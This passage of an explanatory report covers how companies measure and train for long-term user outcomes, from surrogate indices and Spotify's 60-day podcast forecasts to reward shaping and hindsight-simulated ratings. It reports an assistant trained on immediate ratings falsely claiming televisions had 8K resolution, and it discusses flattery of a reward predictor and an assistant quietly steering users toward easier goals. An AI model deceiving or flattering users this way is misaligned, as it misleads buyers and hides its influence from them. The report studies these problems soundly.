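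Facebook detected the clickbait reversal with a holdout, in which a company keeps a random group of users on an old version of its product, or on one without certain features, while everyone else gets the current version. The workshop concluded that no company can validate a surrogate index without running some experiments of this length.

Long experiments have weaknesses too. Teams usually stop a test early if the results look terrible, so the tests that run long provide little evidence about seriously harmful changes. Many holdouts also combine dozens of changes, making it hard to tell which one mattered.

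### Quality scores and survey questions in ranking

If clickbait eventually drives people away, a company has a commercial reason to rank by something besides clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop on this topic that had 18 participants and included representatives of seven major platforms.

Cunningham (2023) observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement consistently keep using the product more than people with chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Clicks are therefore a reasonable guide to retention, though the ranked feeds in these comparisons also included quality checks.

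Companies can often raise retention further with quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. Paid raters or software might score a post for spam, clickbait or useful advice. Participants generally believed that many such scores improve long-term retention, even when they reduce engagement at first.

The other main signal is the item-level survey, a question about one particular post. Five of the seven platforms already used models to predict the answers. At one of them, predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers about whether a political post was worth the user's time, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models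 predicted retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked users of a large social media app how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers, nearly 64,000 from 18 countries, raised the accuracy of predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video had been worth the person's time did not improve the prediction.

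The Meta team then trained a model to predict the answers and used it in ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The paper's subtitle describes the work as capturing "long-term user value," but its longest measurement covers two weeks, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established any longer-run value to users.

Companies have occasionally also looked for effects on people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking typically shifted broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 people in each group. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and compared them with a six-month holdout, but still found no difference in general well-being.

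These results are evidence against large average effects of particular ranking changes over a few months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding from them that platforms have no effect on well-being. For example, publishers change what they produce to suit the ranking, and everyone sees the result, including people in the comparison group, so comparing the groups can miss this effect.

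### Where the industry evidence stops

In nearly all of this work, "long run" means months of product use. The workshop's standard outcome was daily users after six months, and Netflix compared a usage metric at two weeks with the same metric at two months. Participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the metric they wanted to predict. This is good evidence that early use predicts later use. It eases the horizon problem for one outcome, retention, but does not help with the content problem.

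The finding that reversals are rare also concerns a single metric, or closely related ones, at two points in time. Effects on two different metrics can have opposite signs at the same time. Turkish students with ordinary ChatGPT did better than others in practice and worse on an exam in the same 90-minute session. A company could therefore find perfect agreement between engagement at one week and at six months while its users' skills declined throughout.

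But Y doesn't have to be a business outcome. The Riverside test predicted employment, which matters greatly to people's lives, nine years ahead. A company could predict unaided conversation or finished books in the same way if someone had recorded them for earlier users. At present, companies' long-run records are mostly of usage and revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which used such records, an index predicted the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month about as well as waiting did. Choosing whom to target by raw short-term revenue was not detectably better than existing practice.

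### Why a proxy gets worse once it becomes a target

Even if a company had a good index for skill, using it to choose between versions could make the index less accurate.

How well an early measurement predicts a later outcome depends on how people came to score well on it. Past learners who completed many lessons usually did so by studying. A team that has to raise the number of completed lessons will look for any change that does so, including changes unrelated to studying. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. If past ads were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product and went on to buy it. A clickbait ad draws clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an index based on clicks will overestimate sales.

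A few misleading changes can be enough to distort predictions of long-run effects. Imagine a language app tests 100 changes, and 90 improve the teaching slightly while the other 10 only cut lessons into shorter pieces. In past data, each extra lesson was associated with half a minute more conversation three years later.

| | 90 teaching changes | 10 lesson-cutting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lessons completed | 1 each | 5 each |
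| Predicted gain in conversation | 0.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Actual change | +0.5 minutes | −0.5 minutes |

The index exactly predicts the effects of 90% of the changes, but if the company launches the ten changes with the highest predictions, it will be launching the ten that do harm.

A participant at the 2026 workshop described the same problem with retention. A team might notice that people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

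Using several surrogates makes it harder to raise them without improving the long-run outcome. A clickbait ad raises clicks without holding people on the seller's website, so adding time on the site as a surrogate reduces the error. Athey and colleagues make the same argument about schools, where a teacher can coach pupils for one test more easily than for several. A company can also keep one measure out of training and out of the product team's goals, and check whether it fails to improve when the others do.

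Past experiments can provide an initial check on a proxy. Netflix tested a new proxy on 123 past experiments before adopting it, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), and had since computed it for 257 tests. But teams designed the past experiments before they could aim for that proxy. Only new long-run experiments can show whether it still predicts long-run effects now that teams are aiming for it.

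### A study that would reach a life outcome

Nobody knows yet which measurements at six weeks predict whether someone will speak a language three years later, or whether the same measurements work for different kinds of assistant. Researchers could find out by measuring the same people at six weeks and again at three years.

The study would recruit adults who have just started learning a language and randomly assign them to eight versions of an assistant. One would be the standard version, and the others would differ in ways that might affect learning, such as giving complete answers, giving hints or arranging calls with native speakers. Models change too quickly to freeze one for three years, so the researchers would update the underlying model for everyone and keep the differences in behavior fixed.

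At six weeks, researchers would record app use, ratings, days of practice and the results of an unaided test. After three years, an examiner who did not know which version each person had used would hold a conversation with everyone who could be persuaded to return, including those who had given up. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, the study would need about 400 people per version at the end. If half dropped out, it would have to start with 6,400 people across all versions.

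The researchers could then fit an index to seven of the versions, predict the effect of the eighth, and repeat this until they had predicted each one. The table shows invented results, given as the difference from the standard version in minutes of unaided conversation.

| Version | Predicted from use of the app | Predicted from unaided tests | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | +1.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
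| Hints | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Shorter lessons | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Calls with native speakers | −0.5 | +0.1 | +1.6 |

With these results, app use would be a worthless surrogate because it predicts the wrong direction of effect every time. The unaided tests would predict the effects of the first three versions well but would miss most of the benefit of the calls. The study could detect that failure directly because it records both the version and the outcome. Among people with the same test results at six weeks, those who had the calls would be doing better three years later. The researchers would then look for an early measurement that captures this difference, such as whether learners had begun speaking Finnish to anyone outside the app.

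Eight versions, including the standard one, give only seven comparisons. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. This study could therefore comfortably support an index of two or three early measurements, and seven at most. The index would also apply only to people and products like those in the study. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a shared library where researchers record the smallest set of early measurements that has predicted a given outcome across several studies. Their six quarters of employment data would be one entry, for job training.

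A friendship entry could use the three-year trial of assistants and quarrels, with a repaired quarrel as the outcome. A plausible early measurement is whether people phone the friend within a week of falling out. This might predict repair well as long as people decide for themselves to call. If an assistant began urging everyone to call because calls raised its score, the researchers would have to check again whether calling predicts repair.

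## Training a system on delayed outcomes

A prediction of whether friends will make up can help a company choose between two finished versions of an assistant. But training changes the software in thousands of small steps, and each step needs a reward. If the real outcome is three years away, engineers have to reward something that happens sooner. Some health apps base the reward on what a person does in the next hour or day, one proposed recommender learns from return visits over several days, and Spotify uses sixty days of listening. For assistants, researchers have made several proposals and tested one method that simulates the consequences of advice instead of waiting for them.

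### Health apps that learn within a day

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes an experiment in which the app decided at random, five times a day for 42 days, whether to suggest some activity. Researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that the experiment had only 37 participants. Even so, it could produce up to 7,770 decisions with an outcome for each, which is why quick signals are convenient for training. The next version used reinforcement learning to decide when to send a suggestion, in a 90-day trial for people with raised blood pressure.

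Thirty minutes is too short to show whether people are tiring of the prompts, which would weaken the effect over time. Suppose a prompt adds 250 steps in the next half hour but irritates the user, who then walks 15 fewer steps after each of the next 20 prompts. The prompt reduces the user's total by 50 steps, but a system that counted only the first half hour would keep sending it.

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) tested an algorithm whose reward covered the whole day. The trial lasted 24 weeks, and the analysis included 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received daily text messages chosen by the algorithm, a second received random messages from the same collection, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Each morning the algorithm used each person's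 earlier steps and messages, along with details such as age and depression score, to estimate which kinds of message, sent at what time, would lead that person to walk the most that day.

| Group | Estimated daily steps at the start | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Messages chosen by the algorithm | 3,197 | 606 (19%) |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) |

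The algorithm's group improved far more than the others, but it also started lowest. By these estimates it finished only 46 steps a day ahead of the random group, so part of its gain may be a recovery from an unusually low start. It also received more messages, because the algorithm skipped the motivational message 9% of the time, while random selection skipped it 24% of the time. People may therefore have responded to the number of messages as well as to which ones were chosen. The primary outcome was steps, which do not measure whether anyone's diabetes or depression improved.

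*NudgeRank* (2024) reports a much larger program, which sent 1.12 million personalized prompts over 12 weeks. People who received the prompts took more daily steps than people who received none, by 6.17% in one group of participants and 1.89% in another. The program wasn't compared with unpersonalized prompts, so these results don't show how much the personalization contributed.

These apps are the closest working examples of a system trained on momentary reports, since the same kind of algorithm could use an evening mood rating as its reward instead of steps. However, ratings would have more gaps than step counts. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), twelve participants completed daily check-ins on between 13% and 82% of days.

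All of these apps assume that good days add up to a good decade. That is reasonable for walking, because each walk helps keep a person fit. An app could likewise learn which reminder gets Ruth to practice Finnish tonight, but if it counted minutes of practice, struggling through a conversation would earn her the same credit as tapping on words she already knew.

### What return visits reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that time spent in a single session reflects both what people value and what they find hard to stop consuming. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two using when people come back. They assume that an impulsive pull fades quickly, while something people value keeps bringing them back for longer. Psychologists call fast, impulsive thinking "System 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "System 2".

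Their model gives the rate at which a user visits at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is the user's ordinary rate of visiting, and the sum runs over all past visits, at times t′. Each past visit prompts an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through value. β₁ and β₂ set how fast these effects fade, respectively, with β₁ larger than β₂.

In an invented example, a session of gossip clips and a session on Finnish grammar each lead to half an extra visit on average. The gossip works mostly through impulse (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and the grammar mostly through value (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4). With β₁ at 4 a day and β₂ at 1, the sessions add these amounts to the user's rate of visiting, in visits per day:

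| Time since the session | Gossip clips | Finnish grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A company that counted only the extra visits would rate the two sessions as equal, but the timing of those visits distinguishes them. The recommender learns from many sessions which kinds of content produce the slower effect for each user, and it uses this to rank items.

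Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the effects of impulse and value. One condition is that the feed's content does not depend on when the user returned, so a feed that reacts to recent visits would violate it. They tested the method only on simulated users. Ranking by inferred value gave those users as much value as the simulation allowed, while ranking by a mixture of impulse and value gave roughly half as much once the two conflicted even slightly.

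The method needs a lot of data. One of the experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a person opening an app ten times a day 280 years to produce. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users. The method also fails when an impulsive pull lasts as long as real value does, and the model leaves out long-term addiction. If Ruth deletes her Finnish app because she has become fluent, the method could make the opposite mistake and treat her absence as evidence that the lessons were worthless.

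Optimizing over a longer period can change a system's behavior without changing its aim. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) uses equations that ecologists developed for predators and prey. In this model, app use depletes the user's interest as predators deplete prey, and breaks let that interest recover. For one set of invented values, suggesting a break on 40% of visits raises the long-run number of visits by 19%. Users might well welcome the breaks, but the system would suggest them to increase use.

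### Sixty days of podcast listening

Spotify has gone further than this in a working product. Its home page recommends podcasts, and the company wants people to find shows they will keep listening to. It scores each show for each user as

score = P(user tries the show) × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

A show with a 5% chance of being tried and 3 expected days scores 0.15. A show with a 3% chance and 8 expected days scores 0.24, so it ranks higher even though people are less likely to try it.

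A new show doesn't yet have 60 days of data. Waiting for it would leave the company guessing for two months, but a quicker measure, such as whether listeners return the next day, could favor the wrong shows. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem, in which software chooses repeatedly among options and sees results only for the ones it chose. Its method starts with a forecast based on older shows and revises it every day as listening data arrives.

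The revision uses a Bayesian filter, a rule for combining a forecast with new evidence according to how reliable each is. Spotify's filter tracks every day separately, but two numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose that older shows averaged 2 days of listening per listener in the first 10 days and 4 days over the full 60. Across shows, the 10-day average has a variance of 0.25, the 60-day average has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is 0.6. A new show's first 45 listeners average 2.6 days in the first 10. Because 45 people are a small sample, that average carries a sampling variance of 0.05. The update is then

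new forecast = 4 + [0.6 / (0.25 + 0.05)] × (2.6 − 2) = 5.2 days

new variance = 2.25 − 0.6² / (0.25 + 0.05) = 1.05

The forecast rises from 4 days to 5.2, and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to about 1. With 9 listeners, the sampling variance would be 0.25 and the same early result would raise the forecast only to 4.7. Like a surrogate index, the filter predicts a late result from early ones, but it also calculates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the real 60-day result eventually replaces the prediction.

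Thompson sampling uses the uncertainty in the forecasts to choose what to try. The software draws a random number from each show's forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw. If the show above competes with an untested one, whose forecast still has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.25, the software will recommend the untested show about a quarter of the time. This provides data on the untested show, and the software will recommend it less often if its early results are poor.

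The method works for podcasts because early listening strongly predicts later listening. McDonald and colleagues found that, with enough listeners, eight days of data explained half the variation between shows in 60-day listening, and a month explained 95%. The filter also depends heavily on good records of older shows. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) used 8.77 million listening histories in a longer paper, also titled *Impatient Bandits*. When they replaced the forecast learned from older shows with an uninformative one, the method did about as badly in simulations as waiting the full 60 days.

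The paper also reports a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users. Recommendations in both groups aimed to increase 60-day listening, but only the new version used partial results. The table shows the new version's effect on results per appearance of a recommendation on someone's screen.

| Result per recommendation shown | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| People trying the show | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
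| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Spotify then adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide. The tested version simply ranked shows by their forecasts, without Thompson sampling, so the test strongly supports the filter but provides no evidence about the value of deliberate experimentation.

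The measure also covers only listening to the recommended show, so listening that replaced another podcast or reading would still count as a gain. The method learns which shows people keep listening to, but it assumes that one day's recommendation doesn't affect how the same person responds to the next day's, so it could not detect that a beginner's Finnish podcast makes an advanced one worthwhile a year later.

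### Three rewards for an assistant

An assistant's advice is harder to reward than a podcast recommendation because the company usually cannot observe the result. Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of reward, each more costly than the last, but do not report training a system on any of them.

The cheapest method is to reward behaviors that psychologists have linked to well-being and that an assistant can show in a single reply, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's perspective, or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's account. When Ruth complains about the forgotten birthday, this reward would favor a reply that asked what else might be going on in her friend's life. The company can score such replies immediately, but somebody first has to show that these behaviors lead to better outcomes when they come from an assistant.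 Training could also make them habitual, so that the assistant asks about the other person's perspective even when a user describes being threatened.

The next option is to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the user. To train this model, the company needs past conversations with known outcomes. The company can then reward each reply according to how much it improves the predicted outcome.

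The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations, favoring those that people later regretted less or that left them clearer about their situation. This avoids the need to identify which reply made the difference, but the labels are slow to collect. If a company follows 10,000 volunteers for six months and 60% respond, it can form 3,000 separate pairs. Raters who take three minutes to compare two replies could produce the same number of comparisons in 150 hours of work.

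The pairs would also be less informative than they look. Ruth's conversation may have ended well because her friend is forgiving, while someone else may have received better advice but had a worse outcome because their friend was not. The company would have to randomize the assistant's approach among people with similar problems to avoid training it to imitate whatever it said to people with easy lives.

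### How shaping passes a late reward back

The second option has a known danger, which is that an assistant might learn to impress the model that makes the predictions. Potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by Ng and others, limits this. It adds a bonus after every step:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the assistant's reply and s′ is the situation after it. The "potential," Φ, is a score for how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount factor, set to 1 for simplicity.

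Suppose the outcome is 1 if Ruth drafts her next chapter herself within a month and 0 if she doesn't. Φ is the predicted chance that she will, and it drops to 0 when the month ends because nothing remains to predict.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus | Total reward if she drafts it | Total reward if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks what the chapter is for | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
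| Assistant comments on her outline | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| The month ends | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sum | | | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Without shaping, both replies would earn nothing until the month was over, and the training would have to work out which of them had helped. With shaping, each earns its share at once. The bonuses always add up to minus the starting value of Φ, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

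(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (0 − Φ₂) = −Φ₀

The assistant cannot affect Φ₀, which describes the situation before its first reply, so shaping subtracts the same 0.30 from the total whatever the assistant does. The best course of action therefore stays the same. Inaccurate predictions can slow training, but they can't make flattery the best strategy. If flattery raised the predicted chance to 0.90, the assistant would gain 0.60 immediately and lose 0.90 at the end of the month, which is the same net loss of 0.30.

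That protection depends on the real outcome arriving and being used in training. If a company drops the last step to avoid the wait, the assistant keeps the 0.60 it earned by flattering.

Shaping also doesn't help the company choose the outcome. If the company had defined success as a chapter existing at the end of the month, whoever wrote it, the assistant would score best by writing it for her, and shaping would help it learn to do that sooner.

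### Rating advice after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them. They argue that people who rate advice on the spot are rating their prediction of how it will turn out, which the assistant can influence. A shopper who needs an 8K television and is falsely told that a certain set has 8K resolution will be pleased until it arrives, so training on the shopper's immediate rating rewards the false claim.

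In their method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation," the rating comes later in a simulated story:

1. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who knows less about the products than it does.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model works out the consequence from the facts about the product, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The rater sees that consequence and then rates the advice.

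The training covered advice on shopping, restaurants and choosing courses, with 10,000 comparisons for each. An AI model played the customers and raters. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual benefit fell. In one case, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the three options had it.

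Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. The benefit score is −1 for buying something unsuitable and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

| Measurement | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
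| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated an assistant that misled most buyers about the same as one that mostly helped them. This is good evidence that showing raters the consequences can correct a harmful reward, at least when those consequences are facts someone can look up.

Simulating Ruth's life would be much harder. The researchers knew which televisions had 8K resolution, but nobody knows whether writing her chapter for her tonight makes her more or less likely to finish the book. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator still removes the incentive to mislead, because its predictions don't depend on what the assistant claimed. But an assistant can learn a simulator's mistakes without misleading anyone. If the simulator assumed that people who get chapters written for them become confident authors, training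 would favor writing the chapters. Correcting that assumption would take long trials of the kind described earlier, so simulation can't replace them, but it can apply one trial result to thousands of practice conversations.

### How long anyone has waited

None of these systems learned from an outcome that took years to appear. The longest delay before an actual outcome was 60 days, in Spotify's system, and that outcome was more listening. The table compares the methods on the two problems that long-horizon goods pose.

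| Method | Wait for a real result | Main cost | Horizon problem | Content problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day rewards in health apps | 30 minutes to a day | Sensors or daily reports | Solved only if good days add up | Partly solved when the behavior is itself part of the good |
| Timing of return visits | Days | Very long visit histories | Partly solved | Partly solved, for value that brings people back |
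| Updated 60-day forecasts | 60 days | Millions of older records | Solved up to 60 days | Not solved |
| Helpful behaviors in each reply | None | Studies linking each behavior to outcomes | Solved only if the link holds | Depends on the outcomes in those studies |
| Predicted outcomes with shaping | Until the outcome arrives | Past conversations with known outcomes | Solved if the outcome comes late enough | Depends on the chosen outcome |
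| Comparing whole conversations | Until the outcome arrives | Follow-ups with similar people | Solved if the follow-up is late enough | Depends on the follow-up questions |
| Simulated consequences | None | A simulator and evidence to check it | Solved as far as the simulator is right | Depends on what the simulator shows the rater |

Even with shaping, a company that trained on three-year outcomes and replaced its model every six months would get its first results when the assistant they described was six versions old. The company could use those results to improve its predictions and train the current version on the predictions, but this training would leave out the final step, which takes back undeserved bonuses. The company would have to make that correction itself by following new groups of learners for the full three years and retraining the model whenever their Finnish turned out worse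 than predicted.

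## Who sets the long-term aim, and limits on steering people

Following learners for three years makes sense only if speaking Finnish was the right outcome to pick. Someone has to make that choice, whether the user, a theorist with a view of the good life, or the company that writes the assistant's instructions. The system also needs limits on how it pursues the outcome, because software that works toward a distant result can change the person it is supposed to serve along the way.

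### Goals that users state

The Knight-Georgetown Institute defines long-term value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and lets each platform choose how to learn them. Any prediction of those preferences must be based on ones that users, or a representative sample of them, have expressed. By this rule, sixty days of podcast listening would count as long-term value only if listeners said they wanted it.

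The institute's working group turned this definition into proposed rules for platforms and lawmakers. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) propose that every platform offer a choice of recommenders, including at least one designed for long-term value. Minors would get that one by default, or a feed without personalization if the platform knew too little about what gave them long-term value. Platforms would also continuously run holdout experiments lasting a year or more, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. The group wrote these rules with American law in mind. For other countries, it would make the long-term recommender the default for adults too. It does not recommend chronological feeds as the main alternative, because they reward accounts that post constantly.

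One experiment suggests that people like feeds built around their aspirations. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, gave 6,488 people recommendations based either on their actual preferences or on the preferences they wished they had. The "ideal" version got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who used it felt better off, thought their time better spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. Participants gave these answers during the study, so the results show that they approved of the feed, but not whether it helped them become more like the people they wanted to be.

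Stated goals are also imperfect. Ruth might list Finnish grammar because it sounds admirable and then dread every lesson. She might leave out her friendship with her old schoolmate, since few people list staying friends as a goal until the friendship is in trouble.

### Theories of flourishing

A theory of what makes lives go well could fill those gaps. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety work steers AI away from bad behavior, which leaves a wide range of behavior that is harmless but does little good. The paper, whose contributors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, calls for developers to train for flourishing as well. It cites research that counts health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing.

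A company could misuse such a list by scoring Ruth's life against it whether she liked it or not. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want flourishing to be "user-authored," and they distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition." If Ruth asks the assistant to keep her practicing Finnish, she has consented to guidance. The company would be imposing its own idea of a good life if it decided that bilingual people flourish and had the assistant withhold translations.

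Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, trust human preferences much less, but they don't offer a theory of the good life either. They propose a floor that no preference can override. An assistant should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, provided that it stays accurate, honest and within the law. Advice about education could aim at earnings, independence or social cohesion, and they leave that choice to the user's goal. Ruth's assistant would have to give her an honest estimate of how long fluency takes, but it would not judge whether she should want to become fluent.

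So both papers leave most of the decision to the user. A designer can still use the list of goods as a set of questions. An assistant that helps Ruth write down her goals could ask whether there are people she wants to keep in her life, and accept "no".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Most people never state a goal to their assistant, so the developer's written policy often sets the long-term aim. Anthropic's policy for Claude, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user," without being paternalistic or dishonest.

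Askell and colleagues accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection." A user who needs some code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should simply supply it. This changes if the user has said they want to improve. Claude should also be engaging "only in the way that a trusted friend" is, meaning that people return because it does them good and not from compulsion. Anthropic also tracks sycophancy in Claude's behavior because telling people what they want to hear may harm them in the long run.

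OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values. One is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves," according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the passage that deals most directly with long-term interests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The model should consider how a user might feel after more thought. The user might regret an angry email, for instance, or see that a choice "that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments." The model may point this out, but it must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made."

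The two companies largely agree that the assistant may mention the long-term downside and that the user then decides. Neither policy guarantees this behavior, and Askell and colleagues concede that Claude may not live up to the constitution. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The angry email is an easy case, because most people would be grateful for the warning. Ruth's chapter is harder, because she may want it finished tonight and also want to have written it herself, and even long reflection may not settle which she wants more.

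A behavior policy also has to agree with what the company measures. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for." It also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it described as a sign that the product is useful.

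Dropping time spent is an improvement because it removes the reward for prolonging sessions. But the assistant would still score well on both remaining measures if it wrote all of Ruth's chapters, since she would get the chapter she came for each time and come back for the next.

### Three ways to answer "write my essay"

Anderson and colleagues want the user to choose. They propose a mode that anyone can switch on and that the company trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. The ordinary assistant would remain the default. Within the mode, users would pick one of three roles for the assistant: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

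Suppose a student asks an assistant to "write my essay." The table shows how each role might handle it.

| Role | First reply | If the student says "just write it" |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Asks for the topic and length, then writes the essay | It already has |
| Collaborator | Asks what the student wants to argue, and offers an outline to fill in together | Drafts the missing parts and marks which ones it wrote |
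| Coach | Recalls that the student wanted to write unaided by the June exam, and asks for one rough paragraph to comment on | Gives that reason once, then writes the essay or offers to switch roles |

The coach objects by referring to a goal the student set, as Anderson and colleagues recommend, so the student can check the objection and reject it. If the student had never mentioned an exam, the coach would have to ask what the essay was for before objecting. An adult who needs 800 words for a club newsletter by noon may have good reason to want the concierge.

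The right role can also change partway through. A student who chose the concierge role in September might by November be asking the assistant for every essay, including the ones they used to enjoy writing. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant watch for such patterns, point them out, and ask whether the person wants a different role. It would start with a gentle suggestion and become firmer only if the stakes were high.

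They argue that the roles need separate training, because a model that learned to win approval will tend to drift back to pleasing the user whatever its instructions. They also want companies to state what each mode optimizes for and to repeat the same tests after every major update, because otherwise "coach" could be just a different label on the same product. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the three roles, so the case for them rests on the studies of flattery and of tutors that give hints.

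The people who most need an opt-in mode may never turn it on. Few users adopt a platform's controls, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the sycophantic model. Making the coach the default would reach more people, but would also impose it on people who never asked for it.

### Paternalism and disagreement

An uninvited coach is paternalistic because it overrides or pressures people for their own good. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, thinks most people recognize a middle way. "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic," she says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anderson and colleagues rely on three protections: users choose the role, the assistant gives its reasons, and users can overrule it. They admit that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and menu wording still steer people, and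 they want auditors to examine those too.

The power to overrule also has a drawback. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people plan with one self and act with another, and a coach that gives way immediately gives way to the impulsive self on the evenings when it matters. A user could address this by choosing a delay in advance. Ruth might set her assistant to wait until the next morning before drafting any chapter for her, and to wait just as long before canceling the rule. She would still have chosen the restriction herself, and it would delay her by at most a night.

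People also disagree about what a good life is. Caring for a parent at home may look like a sacrificed career in one family and an obvious duty in another. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centers of oversight, with communities adapting systems to their own ideas, so that no one company settles the question for everybody. Kazeev and Phan also want advice to adapt to such differences. In their view, career advice that assumes everyone is an individualist is incompetent. But they oppose adapting facts, or helping with bribery because it is normal locally. Critics could reply that these limits reflect one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that the limits come from a tradition, but argue that each is based on something besides popular opinion, as accuracy is based on reality.

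Letting each user choose the aim does not settle conflicts between people. The student's teacher has an interest in who wrote the essay, and Ruth's friend has an interest in whether the assistant takes Ruth's side. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harming others to the training objective, so someone other than the user would have to set part of the aim.

### Changing goals, private records and lost revenue

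Goals that were right for someone at thirty may be wrong at thirty-five. If Ruth and her partner separate, an assistant that keeps pressing her to practice Finnish is serving a goal she no longer has. Anderson and colleagues would let people change the goal or the mode whenever they like. That protects Ruth from being held to her old plans, but it also gives a company that would benefit from easier goals a chance to steer her toward them. If the assistant talks her out of Finnish, it makes its own job simpler, and the record will include her change of mind but not the assistant's part in it.

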